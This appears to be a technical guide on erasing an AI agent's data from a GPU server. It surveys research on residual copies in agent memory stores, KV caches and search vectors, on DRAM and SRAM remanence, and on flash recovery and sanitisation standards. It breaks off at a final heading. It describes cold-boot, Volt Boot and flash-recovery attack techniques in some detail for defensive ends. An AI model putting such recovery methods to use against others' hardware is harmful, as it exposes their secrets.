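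The summary in this test joined the old records together, so it contained an exact copy of the code. In a second test, no complete copy survived. The researchers stored the parts of the code in separate records, along with a public rule for combining them, and three models reconstructed the code in 62–99% of cases.

Deleting or rebuilding every summary that drew on the deleted record reduced recovery to zero. This worked because the test software had recorded each summary's sources. An operator without such records would have to search for the derived copies or discard all the summaries. The agent may also save a recovered secret in a new note. A filter that blocked the exact code from re-entering memory prevented this, but it did not remove copies already there.

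Some deleted information can still be inferred from records that never mention it. *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a contract that names a firm, a filing that names the firm's owner and dinner records that name the owner's spouse. Together, these records reveal a connection that none of them states. To erase such information, an operator must delete every record that states it and at least one record from every combination that implies it.

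The researchers wrote 456 secrets into long conversations. On average, each secret could be worked out from about sixteen different combinations of messages. Because the combinations overlapped, deleting three well-chosen messages was usually enough to disrupt every combination, and no secret needed more than five deletions. But those messages were hard to find. When the researchers deleted only the messages that stated a secret, models given the remaining evidence could still work it out in 85–99% of cases across five memory designs. After a model chose ten more messages to delete from twenty search results, the rate was still 39–76%. The search looked for messages that resembled the deletion request, but much of the evidence used different words.

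Asking the agent what it remembers underestimates how much data is left. After this clean-up, the agent with the simplest of the five designs could answer about 8–11% of the questions using its own search, but the same model answered 41–46% when the researchers gave it the surviving evidence directly. *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (2026) reports a related effect in models that look up facts in an external database. Their correct answers about deleted facts came mostly from similar entries that remained.

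The secrets in *MemCut* were designed to leave trails, so its figures don't measure how often ordinary secrets leave them. The figures also concern selective deletion. An operator who erases the maintenance agent's entire memory store doesn't need to work out which notes imply which secrets, but does need to find the notes that other agents derived from that store.

**Search vectors.** Deleting a note's text may leave its vector, the list of numbers that represents it in search, in place. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) treats this as a separate kind of deletion, in which the operator scrubs the raw text without recomputing the vectors or changing the summaries. The remaining vector matters because researchers have reconstructed text from vectors, as Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues point out in *Ghost Echoes* (2026).

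In their own experiments, they made 270 deletions across five vector-search systems, and no deleted record appeared in later results. But when they deleted the best match, the average position of the top five results shifted by a median of 0.1522, compared with 0.0412 when they deleted a similar record from outside the top five. They attribute the difference to links that the deleted record left behind in the search index.

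A simpler explanation is that replacing one of five results moves their average by a fifth of the distance between the old result and the new one. A shift of 0.1522 therefore requires only a replacement 0.76 away, on a scale from 0 for identical records to 2 for opposite ones. The researchers got exactly the same shift when they rebuilt the whole index without the deleted record. A fresh index has no old links, so the measure probably detects that the record is missing, not that part of it remains. Someone who can query the system before and after a deletion may still notice it, as the researchers did 61.1% of the time with five queries. They did not consider attackers who can read the index files, which is where an operator should check for the vector itself.

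An operator may also want to remove one exchange from a running agent's session. Deleting the KV cache entries for those tokens leaves traces of the exchange in later entries, because the model used the exchange when it computed them.

In *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, Ramesh (2026) tested three ways to make a model forget one exchange in a conversation. He modified Gemma 3, an open-weight model, to record which cache entries belonged to which exchange. When asked to delete an exchange, the modified model excluded that exchange's entries from use and adjusted the weighting of the rest. He compared this edit with having the model reread the conversation without the exchange, and with telling the model to forget it.

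| Method | Conversations in which the model disclosed the deleted answer |
|---|---|
| Instruction to forget | 54 of 96 |
| Editing the cache | 15 of 96 |
| Rereading without the exchange | 13 of 96 |

By this measure, the edit did almost as well as rereading, and some disclosures may have been lucky guesses or come from text that remained. A more sensitive test on a separate set of 16 records still found a difference. Ramesh used the model's answer probabilities to tell an edited cache from one that had never held the record, with a median score of 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

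The version of his edit that he timed also left the excluded keys, values and token numbers in memory and only stopped the model from using them. It took about 25 seconds, while the unmodified model reread the shortened text in 0.7 seconds. For now, an operator does better to remove the exchange from the transcript, discard the whole cache and let the server rebuild it. The operator also needs to delete later messages that repeat the information, because the model will read them again.

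A model's designers can avoid this problem by planning for deletion. *Memory as a cache* (2026) presents a design in which removing a block leaves exactly the memory that would have existed without it. In tests on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, deleting the block that contained a planted fact reduced recall of that fact to the level of models that had never seen it. These results apply only to the contents of the memory in use, so the freed bytes still need to be cleared.

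### Finding every copy on the example server

The operator should list the copies before shutting anything down, because the table that links KV blocks to sessions is lost when the serving software stops. The checklist below starts with the tray's hardware and works outward.

| Where to look | Copies of the agent's data | How to find them |
|---|---|---|
| GPU registers, caches and HBM | KV blocks from current and finished sessions, shared openings, activations, weights | The serving software's block table; treat free blocks as full |
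| Server RAM | Prompt buffers, freed copies, tokeniser and logging buffers, recently read files, overflow from the KV cache | List every process that handled the agent's text, then search a capture of RAM |
| Data SSDs: live files | Memory files, vector database with its index and change log, summaries, program logs, checkpoints, saved KV caches, weights | Configuration of the agent program, the database and the serving software; records of which notes came from which |
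| Data SSDs: hidden or deleted files | Container layers, volumes, snapshots, deleted files that a program still has open, old contents of free blocks | Lists of containers, volumes, snapshots and open files; a scan of the whole drive |
| Boot SSD | Swap, crash dumps, temporary files, system logs | Operating-system settings, which may also place these on the data SSDs |
| Network cards and management controllers | Messages in buffers, console records | The manufacturer's documentation and tools |
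| Other machines | Backups, central logs, files on shared servers, notes kept by other agents, models trained on the logs | Backup schedules, log-forwarding settings, network records and training-data records |

Ibrahim's markers are also useful here. An operator can put a long random string in an agent's instructions from the start and later search every memory and drive for it. Each match is a copy to erase, and its location often shows which program made it. The search misses copies that software has compressed, encrypted or turned into token numbers, search vectors or KV entries. It also misses any text the system saved without the marker, such as a summary that left it out.

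## Erasing working memory: caches, RAM and accelerator memory

Once the list of copies is complete, the operator can start erasing the memory that needs power to keep its contents: HBM, server RAM, caches and registers. Cutting the power eventually erases nearly all of it, but DRAM can stay readable for seconds or minutes, and for much longer if cooled. On-chip SRAM normally loses its contents far sooner, but someone with access to the circuit board can keep it powered. Memory that held the same values for a long time can keep a faint physical trace of them, even after an overwrite.

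### How DRAM loses its contents

Without refresh, the charge in a DRAM cell leaks away until the circuit that reads the cell can no longer distinguish a 1 from a 0. The usual interval between refreshes is 64 or 32 milliseconds.

Manufacturers set the refresh interval to suit the leakiest cells, because a single wrong bit can crash a program. Most cells hold their data far longer. *Improving DRAM Performance, Reliability, and Security by Rigorously Understanding Intrinsic DRAM Operation* (2023) reports that 24 chips at room temperature showed no errors until the refresh interval reached one second. Briefly switching off refresh is therefore a poor way to erase DRAM, as *CODIC* (2021), a proposal for new memory-chip functions, points out.

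Leakage depends strongly on temperature. *Enabling Effective Error Mitigation in Memory Chips That Use On-Die Error-Correcting Codes* (2022) describes tests on 368 low-power DRAM chips from three vendors. For one vendor, the proportion of failing cells grew as e^(0.22ΔT), where ΔT is the temperature change in degrees Celsius, so a 10-degree rise multiplied failures by about 9. For the other two vendors, the factors were about 7 and 13. The example tray's server RAM is a later generation of low-power DRAM. These formulas hold for refresh gaps of up to about four seconds, so they can't be used to predict what survives minutes without power, but they explain why a hot server loses data faster than a cold one.

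### The cold-boot experiments

In a *cold-boot attack*, someone cuts a computer's power, restores it quickly and reads what is left in RAM. Halderman, Schoen and colleagues measured how much time an attacker has in *Lest We Remember* (2008). They filled parts of the memory of six PCs with a random-looking pattern, left it without refresh for varying times, and read it back with a tiny program that disturbed little of the memory. Random bits match the pattern half the time by chance, so an error rate of 50% means none of the pattern remains.

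At normal operating temperatures, between 25.5 and 44.1 °C, the quickest machine to lose all its data took about 2.5 seconds, and the slowest took 35 seconds on average. Every machine lost data slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Newer types of memory decayed faster. The researchers then cooled the chips to about −50 °C by spraying them with upside-down cans of compressed-air duster.

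| Machine | Time without power | Wrong bits at operating temperature | Wrong bits at −50 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (1999) | 60 s | 41% | none |
| A | 300 s | 50% | 0.000095% |
| B (2001) | 360 s | 50% | none |
| B | 600 s | 50% | 0.000036% |
| C (2003) | 120 s | 41% | 0.00105% |
| C | 360 s | 42% | 0.00144% |
| D (2006) | 40 s | 50% | 0.025% |
| D | 80 s | 50% | 0.18% |

Machine C is evidence against relying on a short power cut to erase memory. After six minutes without power at operating temperature, its memory still matched the pattern slightly better than chance. A module from machine A, removed from the computer and kept in liquid nitrogen for an hour, had only 0.17% of its bits wrong.

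An attacker can recover data even after some bits have decayed. Most cells decay to a fixed resting value that depends on their wiring, so an attacker knows which way a bit has probably changed. The researchers could reconstruct nearly any 128-bit AES encryption key within seconds when 10% of the bits had decayed, because programs also keep values computed from the key in memory. A person can still read a prompt when 1% of its bits are wrong, which corrupts about 8% of eight-bit characters. The server that Ibrahim and colleagues tested also left 13 or 14 copies of each prompt in RAM, which an attacker could compare to correct more errors.

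Restarting the machine overwrote only a few megabytes of RAM on most of the PCs. But the startup firmware cleared all of the RAM on high-end desktops and servers with *ECC memory*, which stores extra check bits to detect and correct errors. It did this because reading ECC memory before writing to it causes false error reports. An attacker could get around the clearing by moving the memory modules to a machine that doesn't clear them. That is hard with the example tray, because its RAM is soldered to the board and its HBM is inside the GPU package. Making the memory hard to move doesn't stop an attacker from restarting the tray with their own program.

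### DDR4, DDR5 and HBM

The firmware company 3mdeb repeated the measurement on DDR4 and DDR5 modules from recent PCs. According to its *Conclusions from RAM data remanence tests* (2025), an attacker is unlikely to extract useful data from most modules after less than 10 seconds without power at room temperature. Some modules kept data for longer, and there was no practical difference between DDR4 and DDR5. The conclusion covers modules without ECC, so it is only a guide for server memory, which usually has ECC.

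Recent memory controllers also scramble data before storing it, so an attacker can't read it directly. Scrambling is much weaker than encryption, and researchers have recovered encryption keys from scrambled DDR4. Other researchers powered a DDR4 module from an external supply while they moved it, so they didn't need to cool it.

None of these experiments measured how long HBM keeps readable data after a power cut. *An Experimental Analysis of RowHammer in HBM2 DRAM Chips* (2023) cites a related study of leakage, which estimated the temperature of HBM2, an older generation, from its retention errors. Those errors come from the weakest cells, so they don't show how long an attacker could read data from the strongest ones. Heat from the adjacent processor should speed up decay when the power is cut, but the decay should slow as the memory cools. Until someone publishes a measurement for the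 HBM in question, an operator has no good reason to apply the ten-second figure to it.

*CODIC* proposes a memory chip that destroys its old contents row by row when power returns, before anyone can read them. This would work after a power cut of any length, but it requires new chips, so an operator cannot add it to an existing server.

### SRAM and the second power rail

An SRAM cell stores a bit in a loop of transistors that needs power to hold it, and has no storage capacitor to keep the bit for a few seconds after power is lost. When power returns, the cell settles at 0 or 1 according to tiny differences between its transistors.

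Mahmod and Hicks (2025), in *SRAM Has No Chill*, tried a cold-boot attack on the caches of a Raspberry Pi 4, a single-board computer. They filled the caches, chilled the device for an hour and cut the power for a few milliseconds. About 50% of the bits were wrong at each temperature tested (0, −5 and −40 °C), so the data was lost. Earlier work had found that SRAM can partly hold data without power for a few milliseconds below −110 °C, far colder than most devices can operate at.

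Their successful attack, Volt Boot, keeps the chip's memory powered instead of cooling it. Large chips save energy by powering their parts separately, through supply lines that run across the circuit board. The researchers found a test point on the line that feeds the processor cores, attached a laboratory power supply set to the same 0.8 volts, and unplugged the computer. The rest of the machine shut down, but the caches and registers kept their contents on 8 milliamps for as long as the probe stayed attached. They then started the computer from a USB drive with a program that kept the caches disabled while reading them.

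Volt Boot recovered test data from the first-level caches and registers without errors. With Linux running, it recovered nearly all of a small array, but only 86–92% of one as large as the cache because other programs had displaced some of its entries. It failed on the second-level cache, which the Raspberry Pi's startup code overwrites. On another chip, startup code overwrote only part of the on-chip RAM and left about 95% of it exposed.

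The three chips they attacked are Arm designs for small devices. Keeping the much larger caches of a data-centre GPU powered would probably take far more current, and they did not try it. But their finding that *invalidating* a cache leaves the data in its cells matters for any server. Invalidation, the usual way to empty a cache, only marks the entries as unusable. On the chips they tested, software had to erase the first-level data cache by writing zeros line by line, and the instruction cache had no equivalent command.

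They suggest three defences. Hardware could reset SRAM at startup, though they rarely found this in practice. Arm's TrustZone feature can keep ordinary software from reading memory marked as secure, even after a power cycle. Startup code could also refuse to run software without a valid signature. *Chypothermia* (2026) describes a newer attack that would get around signature checks because it doesn't run any program on the chip. It uses extreme cold to preserve the memory and physical measurements of the chip to read it.

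### Traces of values held for a long time

Overwriting a cell replaces its contents but does not undo the wear the old value caused. A transistor under constant voltage slowly traps charge, which makes it switch slightly later. A stored 1 wears different transistors from a stored 0, so someone who can measure the wear may be able to infer the old value.

Gutmann (2001), in *Data Remanence in Semiconductor Devices*, describes tests in which SRAM chips changed measurably after 100 to 500 seconds of stress. Their read times then recovered at a rate that depended on temperature:

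| Temperature | Approximate time to recover |
|---|---|
| 75 °C | 1½ hours |
| 50 °C | 3 days |
| 20 °C | nearly 2 months |
| 0 °C | 3 years |

A measurable change in SRAM sometimes reveals the data it held. In the 1980s somebody switched on a bank's security module and found its master keys almost intact in SRAM that should have been blank. *Beware of Discarding Used SRAMs* (2022) describes an experiment in which researchers stored the same black-and-white picture in six small commercial chips and heated them to 85 °C. After as little as four hours, an imprint of the picture appeared in the cells' power-up values. The method compares these values with those from before the ageing, so an attacker needs both. Combining several chips gave a clearer picture. *UnTrustZone* shows that an attacker who holds a device can speed up this ageing, and describes recovering an encryption key, firmware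 and cached secrets that way.

An attacker can sometimes recover erased data without physical access to the device. In *Pentimento*, Drewes, Althoff and colleagues (2023) rented FPGAs, chips whose internal wiring customers can configure, from Amazon's cloud. As the victim, they held 64 random bits on 64 of the chip's internal connections for 200 hours. They then gave up control of the chip and, as the attacker, loaded a circuit that measures how fast a signal travels along the same connections. They set every connection to 0 and repeated the measurement hourly for 25 hours. Connections that had held a 1 recovered faster than those that had held a 0, which revealed the original bits. Amazon wipes its FPGAs between customers, but the researchers report that their technique still works after the wipe.

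The signal was tiny. In a related cloud test, it was at most 0.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) on the shortest connections and 2 picoseconds on the longest. The result was clearer on a factory-new chip in the laboratory, where traces of a 1 faded in 30 to 50 hours and traces of a 0 lasted more than 200 hours. The attacker also needs the same physical chip and must know exactly which connections carried the secret.

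### What imprinting means for model weights

An AI server may keep the same weights at the same addresses for months, which could make it a target for these techniques. But on the example tray those addresses are in HBM, and the clearest evidence of imprinting comes from SRAM and FPGA wiring. Weights stay in the GPU's caches and registers only briefly before other data replaces them. An accelerator that kept its weights permanently in SRAM would be more exposed.

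The evidence on DRAM is thin and old. Gutmann cites a study that found shifts of several hundred millivolts in a memory cell's signal within minutes, which someone could detect by adjusting the chip's reading circuits. He considers changes in the storage capacitor useless for recovering data. The DRAM ageing tests he discusses examined shared circuits such as amplifiers, not individual cells. Modern HBM has different cells and lower voltages, so we can't tell from this evidence whether holding the same weights for months leaves a readable trace.

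Recovering the tray's 372 GB of weights would be a very large job, because an attacker would have to read the traces of about three trillion bits by measuring individual cells inside a stack of chips. But operators often load the same weights onto many servers. If the weights are stored at the same addresses on each, an attacker with several discarded GPUs could combine their weak traces, as the SRAM researchers did with their six chips.

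Nobody would bother to recover the weights of an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3, because they are already public. The agent's own data is also a poor target, because prompts and KV blocks are replaced within hours. A possible exception is a set of standing instructions whose cache entries stay at the same memory location for weeks. The case worth some effort is a secret model on hardware that is about to leave the operator's control.

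To limit the trace that weights leave in memory, an operator can occasionally reload them at different addresses while the model is in use, or store them with every bit inverted half of the time. Gutmann recommends flipping bits this way for encryption keys, though he considered it impractical for large amounts of data. Before giving up the hardware, the operator can also fill the memory with changing data and keep it running warm for some weeks. Drewes and colleagues suggest similar waiting periods for cloud FPGAs. These measures should weaken a trace, but no test here shows how long HBM would need. An operator who cannot accept that uncertainty should destroy the GPUs.

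### The procedure, step by step

The following order suits an operator who controls the machine and trusts its firmware. Overwriting removes data that might survive a short power cut, and cutting the power reaches memory that software cannot address.

1. **Stop the workload.** Switch off swap and crash dumps first, so that nothing writes RAM to the SSDs on the way down. Then end the agent program, the serving software and any service that would restart them. This stops new copies from appearing but leaves the existing ones in freed memory.

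2. **Cut external links.** Disconnect the network, the data drives and the NVLink connections to other trays. Otherwise another machine could send the agent's data back, or hold on to a copy that it fetched during the wipe. The network cards, management controllers and NVLink switches have memory of their own, which a program running on the tray's processors doesn't clear.

3. **Overwrite from a minimal program.** A full operating system occupies too much of the memory it is supposed to erase. A small program can start from a trusted drive, fill all other RAM with random data and read it back, then move itself and overwrite the place where it was. On the GPUs, a similar program fills the HBM. It needs a driver and GPU firmware, and the space they occupy is left out.

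4. **Clear caches and registers.** Begin by forcing the caches to write their contents out, because the last part of an overwrite may still be in a cache and not yet in DRAM. Then fill the data caches with harmless values. On the GPUs, run a program on every compute unit that overwrites its registers and local memory, as Sorensen and Khlaaf proposed. Instruction caches and smaller internal stores may be out of reach.

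5. **Reset the accelerators.** This returns the GPU's internal circuits to a known state, including some that ordinary programs cannot reach. Whether it also clears the HBM depends on the kind of reset.

6. **Remove all power for ten minutes at room temperature.** Take the tray off the rack's power supply, since a normal shutdown leaves standby power on. Make sure that no battery or other supply remains connected and that nothing is cooling the chips. This step doesn't clear flash or the ageing traces described above.

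The ten-minute figure is a judgement and does not come from a standard. It is 60 times the 10 seconds 3mdeb gives for most modules, and it allows for the old machine C, which had not quite finished losing its data after six minutes. It may be far longer than HBM needs.

Three kinds of memory need separate attention because a program can fill every address it sees and still miss them.

*ECC bits.* With ECC on, the memory controller calculates new check bits whenever it writes data, so a complete overwrite replaces the old ones too. If the operator turns ECC off to speed up the wipe, the old check bits could remain and reveal something about the old data. Software normally can't read the check bits, so it can't confirm that they have changed.

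*Spare rows.* Memory chips contain extra rows that can replace faulty ones. In 2001 Gutmann described this as fairly rare and mostly used to fix manufacturing defects. Today NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs can swap a failing row for a spare while in service. The old row then has no address, so an overwrite goes to its replacement. Operating systems similarly stop using areas of RAM that produce errors. The amount of data left in these rows and areas is small, and the power cut should remove it.

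*Reserved memory.* Firmware keeps some memory for itself and hides it from the operating system. According to HPE's figures for RAM of the tray's type, software can't use 32 GB of every 512 GB. That is exactly one sixteenth, which would be consistent with storing check bits there, but an operator can't tell from the figures alone what the hidden memory holds. For this memory too, the operator has to rely on the power cut or on the manufacturer.

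### Clearing by the manufacturer's own tools

Operations called "reset" can have quite different effects on data. NVIDIA's manual for nvidia-smi, its command-line management tool, describes a GPU reset as a way to clear hardware and software state without restarting the machine, for instance after a memory error. This reset is meant for repair, and an operator shouldn't count on it to erase HBM.

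NVIDIA describes a stronger reset for *confidential computing*, a mode that protects a customer's data from the owner of the server. Switching the mode on or off requires a reset, during which the GPU clears its memory and internal state. An operator whose GPUs support the mode can therefore switch it on or off as an additional wipe. Overwriting the memory first still makes sense, because the operator can check the overwrite by reading the memory back but has to trust that the firmware cleared it.

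On the H100, the first NVIDIA GPU to offer confidential computing, this mode encrypts data moving between the CPU and the GPU but not data in HBM. NVIDIA reasons that memory inside the chip package is hard to get at. Because data left in HBM is unencrypted, the operator has to clear it.

Some AMD and Intel server processors can encrypt ordinary RAM with a key held inside the processor. When a restart replaces that key, any data left in the RAM becomes unreadable. The example tray has NVIDIA's Arm-based Grace processors, so its operator cannot assume the same protection.

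### How fast an overwrite could be

An overwrite takes at least as long as the size of the memory divided by the hardware's maximum write speed. NVIDIA specifies up to 8 TB per second for each Blackwell GPU's HBM and up to 512 GB per second for each Grace processor's RAM. All four GPUs and both processors can work at the same time.

| Memory | Size | Combined peak rate | One overwrite | Overwrite and read back |
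|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 744 GB | 32 TB/s | 0.023 s | 0.047 s |
| Server RAM | 960 GB | 1,024 GB/s | 0.94 s | 1.9 s |

Real programs do not reach these rates because refresh and switching between reading and writing take up some of the memory's time. How the program writes to memory matters more than these delays. A simple program writing to RAM at 10 GB per second on one processor core would need 96 seconds for a single pass, so the work should be spread over many cores. Even 96 seconds is short compared with the ten minutes without power.

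## Erasing disks and flash storage

Ten minutes without power should clear the example tray's RAM and HBM, but its five SSDs keep everything they held, including the weights, memory files, logs, checkpoints and old versions of these that no file listing shows. Overwriting the files doesn't reliably erase the data, because a flash drive almost never writes new data on top of old.

### Why flash can't overwrite in place

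A flash chip reads and writes in *pages*, typically 16 KB each in current chips, and erases in *blocks* of hundreds of pages. Writing adds charge to a cell, which turns a 1 into a 0. Only an erase can turn it back, and an erase sets every cell in the block to 1. To change one page in place, a drive would have to copy the rest of the block elsewhere, erase the block and write everything back, which would be slow and would wear out the flash. Manufacturers rate the chips tested in *Security Vulnerabilities in 3D NAND Flash Memory* (Buddhanoy, 2026) for 3,000 to 60,000 erases per block.

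A drive instead writes the new version to an empty page and records the new location in a table. Firmware called the *flash translation layer* maintains this table. The operating system refers to data by logical addresses, and the translation layer looks up the current physical page for each one. The old page becomes stale but keeps its charge.

Stale pages build up until the drive runs short of empty blocks. It then takes a block, copies the pages still in use to another block and erases the first one, a process called *garbage collection*. The firmware also spreads erases evenly so that no block fails early. This *wear levelling* sometimes moves data that nobody has changed. Each move leaves an extra copy until the drive erases the original block.

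This copying takes space, so a drive contains more flash than the operating system can use. Wei, Grupp and colleagues found 6–25% extra in the drives they tested (*Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives*, 2011). At the same proportion, the tray's 15.36 TB of data storage would have 0.9 to 3.8 TB of extra flash. Even 0.9 TB is about 6,000 times the size of the maintenance agent's own files.

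When a block stops working reliably, the drive retires it and replaces it with one from its spare flash. The retired block can keep its last contents, but no logical address maps to it any more.

### What happens to an overwritten checkpoint

Suppose the agent program saves its progress in a 1 MB checkpoint and overwrites the same file each time. The RAID array splits the file equally among the four data drives, so each drive receives 256 KB, or 16 pages. On one of the drives, the following might happen:

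1. **First save.** The drive writes the data to pages 0–15 of block 900 and maps the file's logical addresses to them.
2. **Second save.** The program writes to the same logical addresses. The drive puts the new version in block 2310 and updates its table. Anyone who opens the file now sees the second checkpoint, but the first is still complete in block 900.
3. **Attempted erasure.** The operator overwrites the file with zeros and deletes it. The zeros go to block 3075, and both checkpoints stay where they were.
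4. **Notice of deletion.** The operating system may tell the drive that it no longer needs these addresses, using a command known as TRIM. The drive may then return zeros for them without having changed the cells.
5. **Garbage collection.** The drive eventually erases block 900. On a busy drive this could happen within minutes, but on an idle one it could take months. If the erase fails, the drive may retire the block with some of the checkpoint still in it.

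Some file systems also write each new version of a file to new logical addresses instead of overwriting the old one, so the operator's zeros don't go to the old version's address.

Wei and colleagues wrote 1,000 small files to an SSD, took it apart and found up to 16 stale copies of some files on its chips.

### Reading the chips directly

To test erasure methods, Wei and colleagues filled each drive with an 88-byte pattern, repeated five times in every 512-byte sector. Each pattern carried a serial number and a checksum, so the researchers could identify its fragments even if the drive had split it between chips. They then applied an erasure method, dismantled the drive and read the chips through their pins to bypass the translation layer. The chip reader cost $1,000 to build, and they estimated that a simpler version would cost $200.

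| Method | What they found |
|---|---|
| Built-in erase command | Worked reliably on 4 of the 7 drives that claimed to support it and whose results they could check |
| Overwriting the whole drive | Two passes were usually enough, but one drive still had about 1% of the data after 20 |
| Overwriting a single file | No method removed all the data every time; between 0.01% and 76% remained on SSDs |
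| Overwriting free space 100 times | 79–87% of the deleted data remained on the SSD they tested |
| Applying a strong magnetic field (*degaussing*) | All data remained on all seven chips |

One of the three drives that failed the built-in erase command reported success, but all its data was intact and the researchers could still open its file system normally. The other two had a bug that made the command erase only the first address unless someone had recently reset the firmware, but they reported the failure. An eighth drive encrypted its data, so reading its chips couldn't show whether it had destroyed the key.

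These drives used the older SATA and USB connections, so their failure rate of three in seven is weak evidence about drives that use NVMe, the standard most server SSDs now use to communicate with the processor. The result for single files is still relevant because it follows from the translation layer, which current SSDs also have. One drive falsely reported success, which is a reason to test a model of drive before relying on its erase command.

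### Recovering data from the charge in each cell

Wei and colleagues proposed *scrubbing*, a way for firmware to erase a single page without erasing its block. The firmware would add charge to every cell that still held a 1, so that the whole page read as zeros. Scrubbing caused no errors on chips that store one bit per cell. On chips with two bits per cell, it always corrupted one other page, because each cell holds one bit from each of two pages.

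A scrubbed page contains only zeros, but *Data Recovery from "Scrubbed" NAND Flash Storage* (Hasan and Ray, 2020) describes a way to distinguish the original zeros from those written during the scrub. Flash cells slowly lose charge, so a 0 written months ago has less charge than a new one. Hasan and Ray started to erase the block and interrupted the erase after a fraction of its normal time. The old, weak zeros turned into ones first, so inverting the result gave an approximate copy of the original data.

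They tested this with a black-and-white picture, heating the chip to 120 °C for three hours to imitate long storage. On a Toshiba chip they recovered 77.5% of the bits correctly, and the picture was easy to recognise. On a Micron chip they recovered 53.7%, little better than the roughly 50% expected from guessing. On two other chips the method failed because the erase finished too quickly for their equipment to interrupt it. Recovery also gets harder if the scrub comes soon after the original write, since the old cells have had little time to lose charge.

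Erasing the whole block should be more thorough, because it removes the charge that scrubbing leaves in place. Buddhanoy found that this still leaves a trace in modern *3D flash*, which stacks cells in many layers. The cause depends on the type of chip. *Charge-trap* chips store electrons in an insulating layer that many cells share. In a cell that holds a 1, positive charges from the last erase drift sideways over time, and the next erase doesn't remove them. *Floating-gate* chips store electrons in a separate conductor for each cell. In worn chips of this kind, the insulation partly repairs itself during storage around cells that hold a 0, but not around cells that hold a 1.

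The recovery method is the same for both. An attacker writes zeros to the erased page and heats the chip for about an hour. Cells that used to hold a 1 lose charge faster, so the attacker can separate them from the others by reading the page at a slightly different voltage.

| Chip | Bits per cell | Wear | Bits recovered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge-trap, 64 layers | 1 | New | 62.4% |
| Charge-trap, 64 layers | 1 | End of rated life | 68.6% |
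| Charge-trap, 176 layers | 1 | New | 76.5% |
| Charge-trap, 176 layers | 1 | Half of rated life | 78.0% |
| Floating-gate, 64 layers | 1 | End of rated life | 70.6% |
| Floating-gate, 96 layers | 1 | End of rated life | 67.3% |
| Floating-gate, 64 layers | 2 | End of life | about 65% (one of two shared pages) |

To imitate months of storage, Buddhanoy heated the chips before erasing them, but the effect also occurs at room temperature. A new charge-trap chip held the picture for four days at 25 °C, and about 70% of its bits were still recoverable after erasure.

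These figures are less alarming for an agent's files than a recognisable picture makes them look. If errors fall at random and 78% of bits are right, only about 14% of eight-bit characters and 37% of 4-bit model weights would be recovered intact. Text that the drive stored many times is more exposed. An attacker who could line up nine copies of the agent's standing instructions and take a majority vote on each bit would get about 97% of the bits right.

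The attacker also has to remove the chips from the drive, and the data must be unencrypted. Drives usually scramble data before storing it, although Buddhanoy extracted the scrambling keys from some chips. The recovery tests did not cover chips that store three or four bits per cell, which many current drives use.

Writing new data after the erase weakens the trace. On charge-trap chips, recovery worked only once. On worn floating-gate chips, the picture was still faintly visible after two rounds of erasing and writing random data, but not after three. Writing the exact inverse of the old data worked faster, but an operator can't do that on a finished drive because the translation layer determines which physical page receives each write.

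### What the standards require

Sanitisation standards use three grades, which differ in the attacker they are meant to stop:

- **Clear** removes data from every address that ordinary commands can reach. It protects against someone who plugs in the drive and runs recovery software.
- **Purge** makes recovery infeasible even for a well-equipped laboratory, and can leave the drive usable.
- **Destroy** gives the same protection as purge and leaves the drive unable to store data again.

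The best-known source for these grades is *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (SP 800-88), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The current edition, Revision 2 (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), came out on September 26, 2025, and replaced one from December 2014.

The older edition specified which technique to use on each device. Revision 2 mostly covers how an organisation should run a sanitisation programme. In announcing *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, NIST explains that it removed the details of all techniques except cryptographic erase. For the other techniques, organisations should follow IEEE 2883, the specifications of the US National Security Agency (NSA) or another standard they have approved. The revision also discusses how far to trust a manufacturer's implementation of clear and purge, the problem Wei and colleagues had found in 2011.

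An operator who claims to have wiped a drive "to NIST 800-88" leaves out the technical details unless they also name the technique and the standard that defines it.

IEEE 2883, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, contains binding requirements. According to Suhler (2023), in *IEEE Security in Storage Working Group*, it was written because claims of compliance mean nothing if a standard never uses the word "shall". The first edition, published on August 17, 2022, is still current (IEEE, 2022). A companion guide, IEEE 2883.1 (IEEE, 2025), helps organisations choose among the standard's methods.

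*Storage Security Shake Up*, a presentation from the storage-industry association SNIA, lists several standards in development. IEEE 3406 will set requirements for purging and destroying media, a new edition of IEEE 2883 will refer to it, and IEEE 2883.2 will cover cloud and virtual storage.

### Choosing a method

For an NVMe drive, the main choices are ordinary overwriting, the three variants of the drive's *Sanitize* command, and physical destruction.

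| Method | What it reaches | Grade it can meet |
|---|---|---|
| Writing to every logical address | All addressable data, part of the spare flash, no retired blocks | Clear |
| Sanitize: block erase | All flash that may hold user data, including stale pages and spare flash | Purge |
| Sanitize: overwrite | The same flash, by writing a pattern up to 16 times | Purge |
| Sanitize: crypto erase | All data that the drive encrypted with the key it destroys | Purge |
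| Disintegrating, incinerating or melting | The chips | Destroy |

The drive's own firmware carries out sanitize, so it can reach flash that has no logical address, which ordinary writes can't. The operator can't cancel it once it starts, and if the power fails, the drive resumes sanitizing when power returns. Not every drive supports all three variants, and overwrite is a poor choice for flash because it is slow and wears the drive.

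Block erase is the usual choice for a drive that will stay in use. Buddhanoy's results suggest that a single block erase may not qualify as a purge if the data was unencrypted, since a purge is supposed to prevent recovery even in a laboratory. Filling the drive with random data and erasing it again takes little extra effort and makes laboratory recovery much harder.

**Physical destruction.** Suhler lists only disintegration, incineration and melting as destruction techniques under IEEE 2883, so ordinary shredding isn't enough. A shredder built for hard disks can leave pieces several centimetres wide, so a flash chip could pass through undamaged. The NSA requires solid-state drives that held classified data to be reduced to particles with edges of about 2 mm or less.

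Current flash chips store more than 10 gigabits per square millimetre, so a 2 mm square fragment has cells for at least 5 GB, over 30 times the size of the maintenance agent's own files. Disintegration works because it cuts the wiring needed to read those cells and mixes up pieces whose order only the translation table recorded. An operator with a secret model should run Sanitize before sending a working drive to be ground up, so that little data remains in the fragments.

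Magnetic disks are easier to erase than flash storage because they normally write new data over the old. Wei and colleagues knew of no public demonstration of bulk data recovery from an overwritten hard disk, though overwriting can miss sectors the disk has retired. Degaussing works on both disks and tape.

### Erasing the example tray's drives

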